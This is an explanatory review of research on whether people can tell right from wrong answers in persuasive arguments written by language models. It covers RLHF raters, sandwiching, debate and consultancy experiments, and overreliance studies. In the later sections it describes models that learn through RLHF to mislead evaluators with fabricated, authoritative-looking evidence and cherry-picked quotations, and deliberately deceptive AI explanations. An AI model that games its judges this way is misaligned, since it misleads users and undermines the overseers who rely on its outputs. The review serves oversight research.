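# How reliably people check persuasive arguments written by language models

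## What does it take for a person to check a model's argument?

A large language model is a computer program that learns from huge quantities of text to continue a piece of writing. Its developers then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. Ask one whether a contract is enforceable and it will give an answer with reasons, usually in good prose. It writes good prose for wrong answers too. Somebody has to decide whether to believe it, and researchers run experiments on how well people do this: how often they accept right answers, how often they accept wrong ones, and whether any procedure helps. The literature calls the person who decides the judge. (Some experiments save money by giving the job to a second model, a "model judge".)

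Much of this judging happens before the public sees a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people score or rank a model's outputs, a second program learns to predict their scores, and training pushes the model towards outputs that the predictor rates highly. Outputs that fool the raters therefore earn reward. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF trains a model to sound truthful, whether or not it is. Developers also rely on human judgments to evaluate finished systems on questions with no answer key. After release, people who ask a model about a rash or a tenancy dispute have to judge its explanation for themselves.

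In any of these settings, the judge may know less about the subject than the model does, and the gap grows as models improve. Scalable oversight refers to methods that try to let a weaker judge evaluate a more capable system's work.

### Convincing and correct

In this research, a persuasive argument is a text that raises a reader's belief in a claim, whether or not its reasoning is good. When people argue with each other, persuasiveness and good reasoning probably go together often enough that one is rough evidence of the other. A colleague who can lay out six orderly steps has usually done some work. A language model can lay out six orderly steps as easily for a wrong answer as for a right one, so their orderliness is much weaker evidence of good reasoning.

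There is some direct evidence that readers still treat an explanation's length as a sign that the answer is right. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments in which Steyvers and colleagues showed 301 participants explanations of different styles. Longer explanations raised people's confidence in the answers but did not improve their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The same paper adds that explanations can help when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the reader's.

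An explanation can mislead even when its writer isn't trying to persuade. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) tested 14 model judges on wrong answers, with and without an explanation attached. A plain justification lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong answers by 12.7 percentage points on average, and an explanation written to persuade lowered it by 12.5. People may react differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that only deliberate manipulation is dangerous.

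### What accuracy hides

To score a judge, someone has to know the correct answer, called the ground truth, and keep it from the judge. The ground truth may come from an exam key, specialists or a vote among careful readers, and any of these can be wrong. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the judge ends up with the correct answer. Most papers report accuracy in their abstracts, though it can be close to useless on its own.

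Suppose a model answers two-option questions and is right 75% of the time. A judge sees each answer with an argument for it and either accepts the answer or rejects it, which amounts to choosing the other option. Ann accepts every answer. She scores 75%, but her false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that a judge accepts as correct, is 100%. Ben reads carefully and accepts 85% of the right answers and rejects 45% of the wrong ones. He earns 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.6375 from the right answers he accepts and 0.25 × 0.45 = 0.1125 from the wrong answers he rejects, so he also scores 75%.

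About 82% of the answers Ben accepts are right, against 75% of the model's answers overall, so his acceptance, unlike Ann's, is evidence that an answer is right. But half of his rejections are mistakes. Right answers are three times as common as wrong ones here, so rejecting 15% of the right answers exactly cancels the benefit of catching 45% of the wrong ones. With a better model, he would be less accurate than Ann, even if he read the arguments just as well.

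How easily a judge is satisfied also matters. Psychologists model this with signal detection theory, which assumes that each argument leaves an impression of some strength, that right answers leave stronger impressions on average, and that the judge accepts any answer whose impression is above a threshold. Discrimination (d′) is the distance between the average impressions left by right and wrong answers, measured in standard deviations. The threshold, called the criterion (c), is a separate quantity. Suppose Cat has the same d′ as Ben but a lower threshold, so that she accepts 95% of right answers. If the impressions follow bell curves of equal width, she will also accept about 77% of wrong ones.

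| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy if the model is right 50% of the time | Accuracy at 75% | Accuracy at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann, who always agrees | 100% | 100% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| Ben, who checks imperfectly | 85% | 55% | 65% | 75% | 83% |
| Cat, as discerning as Ben but more lenient | 95% | 77% | 59% | 77% | 91% |

With the 75% model, Cat's accuracy is two points higher than Ben's, but she lets through far more errors. Ranking the three by accuracy would put her first, which would be fine for some purposes, such as a quiz, but not for training a model or catching a dangerous mistake.

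The 75% figure also appears in a real experiment. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) gave 106 freelancers 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4, an OpenAI model. Those answers were right 75% of the time, so a participant who always agreed would have scored 75%. After about 20 minutes of online research per question, one group reached 74% accuracy, and the other, which also had research tips from the model, reached 73%.

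Experimenters need to measure both reliance and accuracy, because an explanation can make people follow a model more often without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict from a table of facts whether a student would pass a course, or whether a person earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, and some also saw its explanation, written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the model significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with the prediction alone, but their accuracy barely changed. An exploratory analysis suggests this was because explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions as much as on right ones, and in some cases more. An experiment that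 measured only reliance might have counted the explanations as a success.

A judge's confidence also needs to be well calibrated. For example, about 80% of the answers they call 80% likely should be correct. The usual measure is calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bins of judgments grouped by stated confidence. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bin with 42% confidence and 39% accuracy, an error of 3 percentage points.

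But a person can be well calibrated without checking anything. If Ann says "75%" to every answer and 75% of the answers are correct, her calibration is perfect. Distinguishing her from Ben requires a score that also rewards being informative, such as the Brier score. This is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is correct, 0 if not), so lower is better. Ann gets 0.188. Ben is also perfectly calibrated if he says 82% when he accepts an answer and 50% when he would reject it, but he gets 0.169.

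Michael and colleagues used a harsher rule. Their judges scored the base-2 logarithm of the probability they had put on the correct answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round of argument they asked for. Before that deduction, a judge who says 50% scores −1, and one who says 90% scores about −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. Judges therefore do best, on average, by reporting how confident they actually are. The penalty for extra rounds matters too, because without it a judge could keep asking for rounds until they had seen the whole source text and no longer needed to trust anyone.

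### Building a judge who knows less

People worry most about a model that is more capable than anyone available to check it, but in that case nobody can supply the ground truth. Sandwiching is a way around this problem. Bowman and colleagues describe an experiment that uses a task on which the model is more capable than a typical person but less capable than an expert. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model without any help from experts, including written material. Experts mark the results only at the end. In the standard example, people with no clinical training try to get a model to give only sound medical advice, without consulting clinicians or medical papers. If clinicians then found the advice sound, there would be some reason to trust the same method on tasks where no expert is available.

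In the full design, the non-experts may retrain the model, and they must judge for themselves when it has become reliable. In actual experiments, researchers usually only let participants talk to the model, and they use an existing answer key in place of the experts, which limits the method to questions that have a key. Bowman et al. and Michael et al. also told participants the correct answer after each question so that they could learn which tactics worked. People who oversee a model on an open question don't get that feedback.

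A cheaper way to make the judge know less is to create an information gap, in which whoever argues can read a source that the judge cannot. Studies most often use passages from a reading test called QuALITY. To build it, Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) hired 22 writers to read passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and write four-option questions that take more than a quick search to answer. One question from the hard half of the test is about how someone called Sara feels about a car advertisement. The correct answer is that she is sorry she reacted before watching all of it, but someone who skimmed the passage could easily choose the option about glorifying the military.

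Each question then went to two sets of annotators. Five people had 40 seconds with the passage and 5 more to choose an answer. Three or five others read the whole passage without a time limit. The majority answer among the untimed readers became the answer key, and a question counted as hard if most of the timed readers missed it. That left 6,737 questions, 3,360 of them hard. New readers with full access to the passages then answered a sample of the questions, and their majority answer matched the key 93.5% of the time, or 89.1% on the hard ones.

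Michael and colleagues took hard questions about science-fiction stories, kept the correct option and the most tempting wrong one, and hid the story from the judge. The debaters had read the story and could reveal short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. General knowledge is almost no help with invented stories, and in 91% of the debates the judge began with a probability between 45% and 55%. Some of the official answers were doubtful, so a judge marked wrong on one of those questions may still have reasoned well. People who had read the stories called 10% of the questions arguable and thought the official answer probably or plainly wrong on another 3%, so the team put the best achievable accuracy at roughly 92.5%.

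The larger limitation is that judges who can't see the passage lack only a text, and half an hour with the story would remove most of the difficulty. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that very capable models will also differ from people in reasoning and knowledge, and that experiments should include those gaps. A judge may have every relevant fact about an operation on the page and still be unable to follow the argument. Success with hidden passages is therefore evidence that people can use selected quotations well, but weaker evidence about how they handle arguments too difficult for them to follow.

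### What to compare the judge with

The simplest baseline is the accuracy of a judge working without the model's help. If the judge can't see the source, this shows how far guesswork and background knowledge go, and if the judge can see it, this gives a rough ceiling. A method that does no better than the unaided judge has added nothing. But doing better is easy, because a judge can manage it by blindly deferring to a good model.

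A study therefore also needs to measure the accuracy of the model alone, which is what a person would score by always copying its answers. But a person with access to the model can beat both the model's score and their own unaided score without evaluating any argument. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers to a four-option test and guesses the rest, for 55% in all, and the model gets 60% on any kind of question. If the person answers when they know and otherwise copies the model, they score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.60 = 76%. Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of the gain on exam questions in the sandwiching experiment by Bowman's team. The strategy's gain over the model alone shrinks as the questions get harder, and it disappears once the person knows none of the answers.

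In consultancy, a single adviser, human or model, defends an answer that the experimenters assign, and the judge may ask questions. The assigned answer is right half the time, so a judge who always agrees scores only 50%, and there are enough wrong answers to give a reasonable estimate of the false positive rate. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of RLHF, with an adviser who tries to deceive the judge whenever the assigned answer is wrong. Accuracy still needs to be calculated separately for correct and incorrect advisers, because one judge might by chance get more incorrect advisers than another. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) does this for its 21 human judges, then averages the two figures.

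Studies usually compare debate, in which two arguers defend opposing answers before a judge, with consultancy. Debate differs from consultancy in two ways, because the judge sees a case for each answer and also sees each side respond to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) separates the two effects with "double consultancy", in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither arguer has seen the other's. If judges are more accurate with debate than with double consultancy, the improvement should come from the rebuttals.

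Consultancy cannot test how people treat an adviser they have good reason to trust. An adviser that is right only half the time invites suspicion, and Kenton and colleagues concede that this probably makes consultancy a weak baseline. In open consultancy, the adviser argues for the answer it chose itself, so it is right as often as the model is. This is much closer to a conversation with a chatbot, and it tests whether a judge can catch occasional errors from a usually reliable source.

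In tests by Kenton and colleagues, which used models as judges, the adviser chose correctly on 88% of the questions with a hidden source, so a judge who always agreed with it would also have scored 88%. Researchers therefore need to count separately how often judges catch the adviser's errors. Those errors are few, twelve in every hundred questions, and they are an unusual sample, because the questions a model gets wrong are probably harder than average.

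## How often do non-experts accept a wrong answer that is well argued?

In an early experiment, from 2022, Bowman and colleagues asked people to answer hard four-option questions while chatting with a model that often made mistakes. Some questions came from MMLU, a collection of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. Others were about stories from the QuALITY dataset, with a five-minute limit, which is too short to read a story properly. On both tasks, people scored higher with the model than they did without it, and higher than the model did alone.

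| | Exam questions | Stories in five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People chatting with the model | 75% | 77% |

These figures come from only four people per task. Bowman's team hired five for each task but excluded one from each group who scored so well without help (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories) that they could hardly stand in for a judge who knows less than the model.

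The chats also made people overconfident on the exam questions. Their average confidence rose from 54% without the model to 80% with it, exceeding their accuracy, and their calibration error doubled from 6 to 12 points. The team combined the four people's answers into a vote weighted by confidence. When the vote's confidence was 99%, the highest the scoring allowed, it was right only 81% of the time.

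One example shows how a careful person can still accept a wrong answer. A participant had to say which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 psychology experiment. The participant asked the model three times, each time in a fresh conversation so that earlier replies couldn't influence later ones. The model first praised democratic leadership without naming the most productive style, then put democratic leadership first, and finally ranked a "participative" style above both democratic and authoritarian leadership. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian". Asking again is a good way to catch errors that a model makes at random, but here the replies disagreed and none of them pointed to the right answer.

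### Where the gain came from

Bowman's participants thought cross-examining the model had helped them. They asked it for individual facts before mentioning the question, or asked separately whether each option was true or false and looked for inconsistencies.

Recchia and colleagues later reviewed the transcripts and came to doubt this explanation for the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong, and they did best on questions where they sent none. Each extra message was associated with about 7% lower odds of a correct answer. The team found the same pattern in a replication with a stronger model. Asking questions probably isn't harmful in itself, since people ask more about things they find difficult. But the pattern fits a simpler strategy, in which participants answered the questions they knew and copied the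 model's answers to the rest.

The published scores are also roughly what this strategy would produce. If people alone scored 57% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest, they knew about 43% of them. If they then answered those themselves and copied the model on the others, they would score 76% using the model's answers when simply asked (57% accurate), or 80% using its answers from the best method (66% accurate). They scored 75%, which they could have reached without evaluating any arguments. This match doesn't prove that they used the strategy, because the same calculation gives 72% to 77% for the stories, where the participants seem to have done something else.

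For the stories, the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. Participants had the text on their screens and used the model to navigate it. One asked for quotations that contained the answer and checked the model's replies against the story. Others searched the story for names and objects the model had mentioned. They could properly check what the model told them because they had the story as an independent source.

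### Judges with nothing to fall back on

Recchia's team wanted to know how people would do when they had little knowledge of their own. For a preliminary study, they wrote two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban that lay people answer only slightly better than chance. They recruited 192 people online and gave each one question per subject. Participants gave a first answer, chatted with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, and then answered again, taking about seven minutes per question. The instructions included the tactics that Bowman's participants had recommended. Half of the participants began by reading two arguments written by the model, one for each answer.

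Each participant saw four questions, exactly three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Copying those answers would therefore have earned a score of 75%. Participants scored 55% at the start. After the chat, the group that hadn't read the paired arguments scored 69%, significantly below 75%. The group that had read them scored 73%, and its difference from 75% could be due to chance.

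Each of the 192 participants saw one question that the model had answered wrong. Recchia and colleagues report that 72 participants ended up with the right answer to that question, while the other 120, or about 62%, settled on the wrong answer or stayed undecided. When the model was right, participants agreed with it about 82% of the time, an estimate based on their overall accuracy. They could therefore tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent.

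Participants did worse than the 72 successes suggest. In 20 of those, the model switched to arguing for the correct answer during the chat. In 4, the participant seems to have picked the opposite of what they meant, and in a handful of others, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, or broke the rules by looking it up. In the remaining 40, participants noticed that the model had contradicted itself or pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions. They therefore caught about one error in five by questioning the model, as the method was meant to help them do.

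People who read an argument for each side were more accurate when the model was wrong, and the team detected no loss of accuracy when it was right. This finding was exploratory. The people who read both arguments also had worse Brier scores (0.376 against 0.329), because those who had not read them put more confidence in the model, which was usually right.

### Twenty minutes with a search engine

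Giving people seven minutes and only the model to consult is a harsh test. In the team's main experiment, 106 freelancers could use the web and earned $17.50 for each of their 48 questions. They used a slider to show how likely they thought each answer was, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and moved the slider again. They then researched the question online, without help from other AI systems, and gave a final probability. The instructions described the model as "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

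Half of the participants also got six questions that GPT-4 had written to help them research and check its answer. One item asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The two options differed in a single word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Its first two suggestions were to look up those two words, which seems like good advice.

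The guidance made no significant difference (73% accuracy with it, 74% without), and both groups scored just below GPT-4's 75%. So on average, people rejected at least one right answer for every wrong answer they caught. In the first wave, those with guidance did slightly but significantly worse (72% against 74%). For the second wave, the researchers changed the instructions and offered $15 for each correct answer, and the gap disappeared.

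One reason is that much of the guidance was poor. Specialists reviewed the suggestions for the twelve questions GPT-4 had got wrong and judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Even among those GPT-4 had marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. Each question came with at least one useful suggestion, but participants had no way of knowing which it was, and they had only 20 minutes to follow up six suggestions in subjects such as surgery or the law of evidence.

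Ten more people answered the questions using the web alone, without seeing GPT-4's answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than all 106 participants in the main experiment, and two others scored 50% and 58%, worse than almost all of them. The group was tiny and the researchers had not assigned people to it at random, but the wider spread would be expected if seeing the model's answer pulled everyone's score towards the model's, even for the people best at research.

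### Finding nothing wrong

More worryingly, after participants had read GPT-4's answer, 20 minutes of research to check it made them more confident in it on average, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use.

Many of them explained why. One person, who had wrongly accepted an answer about hearsay evidence, wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." Another did all the suggested research, found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer, and concluded that the AI must be right.

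How much a judge should be reassured by a search that finds no errors depends on how likely the search was to expose an error if there was one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an answer has a 75% chance of being right. A lay person's research turns up a contradiction one time in five when the answer is wrong, and something that merely looks like a contradiction one time in twenty when it is right. Finding nothing should then raise the judge's confidence from 75% to 78%. A specialist whose searches expose nine errors in ten could go from 75% to 97% on the same result. But the two searches feel much the same to the person doing them, and someone who knows little about surgery would also struggle to estimate how many surgical errors they would miss.

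A small rise in confidence after an unsuccessful search is reasonable, even if the answer later turns out to be wrong. The average rise is harder to justify. In the example, a judge who reasoned correctly would become slightly more confident in four wrong answers out of five, but would find a contradiction in the fifth and drop from 75% to 43% confidence. Recchia's team measured confidence in log odds (the logarithm of the probability for an answer divided by the probability against it), and on that scale the single drop is about twice as large as the four rises combined. Average confidence in wrong answers should therefore have fallen, but in the experiment it rose.

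The team attributes this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, notice and remember whatever fits one's existing beliefs. Participants already believed that the model was probably right. A model's answer to a legal question contains many separate claims, and most of them may be true even when the conclusion is false. If readers gain confidence each time one of these claims checks out, a wrong answer with nine true sentences will seem very solid after they research it. Another possible explanation is that the web itself was misleading on these twelve questions. GPT-4 learned from large amounts of online text, so it may have got them wrong for the same reason that people searching online did.

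Automation bias is a related tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. One participant who couldn't follow the legal material wrote: "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". It is hard to tell how much of the deference in these experiments was bias. In the preliminary study, chatting with the model raised the probability that participants gave to its original answer from 53% to 81%. Most of that shift was sensible, since that answer was right 75% of the time and participants were right 55% of the time on their own. To isolate automation bias, the researchers would have needed to show other participants the same answers and say that a person with the same track record had written them.

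These results have clear limits. GPT-4 was already old when the paper came out, and current models would probably get more of the questions right and make fewer obvious slips in the rest. The main experiment's findings about wrong answers depend on twelve questions. Two-option questions are also easier for a judge in one respect, because a judge who doubts one answer can choose the other, whereas someone who rejects a wrong answer to an open question still has to find the right one. The methods were simple, and Recchia and colleagues say their results reveal little about more elaborate procedures, such as debates in which the two sides answer each other.

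### Explanations for wrong answers

In these experiments, people saw the model's answer and its reasoning together, so it is hard to know how much the reasoning affected whether they accepted the answer. Two older studies compared people who saw explanations with people who didn't.

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to mark claims as true or false. The claims came from a game in which players use Wikipedia to write statements that will fool others, so they were hard to judge by instinct. Some participants saw only the claim. Others also saw ten relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia, an explanation by GPT-3.5 of why the claim was true or false, or both. A last group saw two explanations by the model, one for the claim and one against it. The researchers had given GPT-3.5 the Wikipedia paragraphs, and its verdicts were right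 78% of the time.

Across all claims, the explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%, about as much as the Wikipedia paragraphs did (73%), and people needed one minute per claim instead of two and a half. The explanations looked less successful when the researchers separated the claims the model had judged correctly from those it had judged incorrectly.

| What participants saw | Accuracy where the model was right | Accuracy where the model was wrong |
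|---|---|---|
| The claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| The model's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

In Si's study, people who read a wrong explanation accepted its verdict 65% of the time, so they were less accurate than if they had guessed at random or read no explanation. The figure was similar in Recchia's preliminary study, at about 62%, although the questions were different and participants could talk to the model. Si's participants spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, which suggests that they did not find the wrong ones suspicious. Asked for their reasons, they often said that the explanation looked convincing, especially where it quoted Wikipedia, even when the quotations or the reasoning were wrong.

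People who saw both the paragraphs and the explanation were right on only 43% of the claims that the model had got wrong, which is not significantly better than with the explanation alone. They did no better even though they could check the explanation against the paragraphs. They also spent longer reading, and many said that they relied mainly on the paragraphs. The result was similar in Recchia's main experiment, where people also had independent sources and had already seen the model's answer.

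When participants saw explanations for both sides, their accuracy rose from 35% to 56% where the model was wrong, but fell from 87% to 73% where it was right. They could no longer adopt the model's verdict and had to decide which of its two arguments was better, and sometimes the argument for the wrong answer included an invented fact. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history for wins. The model correctly put him fifth in its argument against the claim but repeated that he was third in its argument for it, which leaves someone who doesn't follow baseball with little basis for choosing. Recchia's team found no such loss with their paired arguments, perhaps because their participants could also question the model.

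When Si's participants did reject a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that it contradicted itself. One claim was that the American judge Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. GPT-3.5 labelled this false, but its explanation was that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx. A participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Many of the 40 successes in Recchia's preliminary study also depended on spotting contradictions. This defence is fragile because newer models probably contradict themselves less. As Recchia and colleagues point out, it also won't expose a model that is consistently mistaken or competently deceptive.

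In that study, GPT-3.5 made its mistakes when simply asked whether the claim was true. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), the researchers deliberately had GPT-3, an even older model, argue for the wrong side. They asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), before and after feedback from an AI. Some participants received only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while others also received a reason. About half of the feedback was deceptive.

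A wrong label from the AI, with no explanation, raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72 points. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points, a bit less than half the effect of the label itself. Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. That comparison was not part of their registered plan, and the difference may arise because people who already lean towards the right answer have less room to move when an honest explanation agrees with them.

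Participants who did well on a test of careful thinking were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe a false one after reading such an explanation. People believed false headlines less, by 0.35 points, when the stated reason could be true without the verdict being true, apparently because they noticed that the reason didn't support the conclusion. Readers can notice this from the text alone, but they need to know the subject to spot a false premise in a logically valid argument.

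The trivia items also show that researchers can be fooled. The paper lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true and labels as deceptive the explanation that the box is bright orange, but flight recorders are orange. This error doesn't affect the figures above, which come from the headlines.

According to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), Kim and colleagues later found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, whereas sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. The same paper cites an experiment in which confidence scores gave people a better idea of how much to trust a model overall. The scores did not make their decisions more accurate, because people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones that had the same score.

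### Everyday use and feedback

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment closer to ordinary chatbot use than marking claims as true or false. The researchers planted plausible errors in a model's replies and recorded what participants did as they answered a quiz, summarised an article or planned a trip. Participants had the source material and a search engine on screen alongside the model. A summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) gives the number of participants as 77. Those who accepted few errors first made sure they understood the task and then looked closely at specific parts of the material. Those who accepted many tended to skip that step and paste in whole paragraphs from the model. Some of them hesitated over an error but still accepted it.

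In a conversation, a model can also respond to a person's objections. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that was told to argue either for or against it and was allowed to lie. The model shifted average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model as more informative when it promoted the conspiracy, and came away with more trust in AI. However, large changes of mind were more common when the model argued against the theory, and a later correction undid the effect of the false arguments. Participants were reporting their beliefs after a chat, not checking an answer, but the result gives little reason to hope that false arguments will sound less convincing than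 true ones.

Experience might teach people to be more careful if they find out when the model has misled them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that participants were just as likely to be persuaded by a model that had been wrong in the last four rounds as by one that had been right in all four. The paper links this to a lack of feedback. When participants learned the correct answers, they adjusted how much they relied on the model, though often not enough. Their reliance fell to about chance only when they had initially been very confident in their own answer and had seen that the model's advice was consistently unhelpful.

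## Does training make models more convincing than they are correct?

The models in those experiments mostly made their mistakes by accident, and readers often accepted those mistakes. RLHF rewards answers that readers like these approve of, so if a certain way of writing leads readers to accept wrong answers, training should make the model write that way more often, even if no one intends it.

### Three rewards

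Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They distinguish three rewards, or ways of scoring a model's output. The true reward is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it isn't. Determining it usually takes several experts with no time limit, which is too expensive for training. The human reward is one person's verdict after a limited time. Even that is too expensive to collect for every output, so training relies on an automatic substitute, the training reward. This usually comes from a reward model, the program that predicts raters' scores.

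Any bias in the human verdicts carries over to the training reward. Wen's team cites studies by Hosking, Sharma, Kabir and their colleagues as evidence that people approve flawed answers that are assertive, long or sycophantic (flattering readers or agreeing with what they already think). A reward model that learns from such approvals will probably score confident, long and agreeable answers higher. Wen's team also cites a study in which Singhal and colleagues trained a model on a reward learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, and the model's replies became longer and worse.

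A model is reward hacking when it raises its training reward without getting better at the task. This is often easy to spot. For example, one early model that was rewarded on an automatic measure of summary quality wrote summaries that people could barely read. Judge hacking, in which a model wins approval through the judge's systematic errors, is more dangerous because people can't detect it by looking at the outputs.

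Some simple algebra shows why training might lead there. Suppose a model is right on a share *c* of questions, and a rater approves a share *t* of its right answers and a share *f* of its wrong ones, so that *f* is the false positive rate. Then:

approval = *c* × *t* + (1 − *c*) × *f*

Suppose a model is right half the time and a rater approves 85% of its right answers and 45% of its wrong ones (these numbers are invented). The model's approval rate is 65%. If it learns to answer three-quarters of the questions correctly, its approval rate rises to 75%. If it learns nothing about the subject but makes its wrong answers convincing enough that the rater approves 65% of them, its approval rate also rises to 75%. Both changes earn the same reward, so the model will probably make the easier one first. On questions too hard for the model, the easier change is likely to be more convincing writing.

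The formula also implies that the problem should be small when the model is rarely wrong and the rater is good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Each extra point on the false positive rate then adds very little approval (1 − *c* points), while each extra point of correctness adds a lot (*t* − *f* points). If the rater can't tell right answers from wrong ones, extra correctness adds no approval.

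### Approval before and after training

Wen's team needed tasks with an answer key so they could compare people's verdicts with the truth. For reading, they used questions from QuALITY, each reduced to the correct option and the most tempting wrong one. A model had to pick an option and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of difficult coding problems averaging 34 tests each, and counted a program as correct only if it passed every test. Both models were small, with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) each.

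The team trained the reading model twice, with different reward models. One had learned from people's verdicts on arguments about QuALITY stories, and the other from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose the better of two replies. There weren't enough human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so the team first watched how programmers check code. Because the programmers wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, the team rewarded the coding model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. People's verdicts later correlated more strongly with this crude reward (0.59) than with whether the programs were correct (0.49).

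Thirty-five freelancers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, then judged the reading answers. They could see the passage but had only three minutes per question, and a QuALITY passage takes about 15 minutes to read in full. Ten students with experience programming in Python judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each one and could run their own tests. The researchers had already removed candidates who were careless or agreed with the model blindly. None of the evaluators knew whether an output came from the model before or after training, and they were all paid more for correct verdicts.

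| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were mistaken, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, learned from verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, learned from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

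Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise in that column doesn't come from a change in which questions it missed. The evaluators accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers to the reading questions, more than the half they would have accepted by flipping a coin.

The published figures suggest that training made right and wrong outputs harder to tell apart. If the evaluators had simply become more lenient, as Cat was compared with Ben, they should have accepted more right outputs too. In programming, approval rose by 14.3 points and the share of mistaken verdicts by 14.4. An extra approval removes a mistake if the program is right and adds one if it is wrong. Since correctness hardly changed, practically all of the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. With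 the first reading reward, mistakes rose by more than approvals did, so the evaluators must also have approved fewer right answers (about ten points fewer, if half of the answers were right).

The evaluators tried at least as hard when they checked the trained model's work. Those who judged reading answers used the full three minutes before and after training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, made more mistakes after training, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people. The evidence is weakest for programming, with only ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

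As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward and tested them on 160 of the 250 questions. Correctness improved, approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the flawed reward. For the reading questions, the true reward did not depend on the quality of the argument, and people often found the arguments unconvincing and said they were unsure. This suggests that the flaws in the earlier reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the earlier results.

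### What the evaluators missed

Before training, the reading model's arguments often had obvious faults. The model made up irrelevant or nonsensical evidence, or switched from defending one option to defending the other. After training, it still made up evidence, but the evidence looked authoritative. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong answer, and it defended the same option throughout. The remaining faults were subtler, such as mistaken claims about cause and effect.

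One question asked whether the Belphins, who rule Earth in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race. The model wrongly chose the alien race both before and after training. An evaluator who read the earlier argument noticed that the quoted text didn't support this answer, but an evaluator who read the later one wrote that it "provides the evidence needed and thus the answer is correct."

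In the studies by Si's and Recchia's teams, people who caught a wrong answer had often noticed that the model contradicted itself. Wen's models learned to contradict themselves less, although the training wasn't designed to teach this, presumably because wrong arguments that contradicted themselves won less approval.

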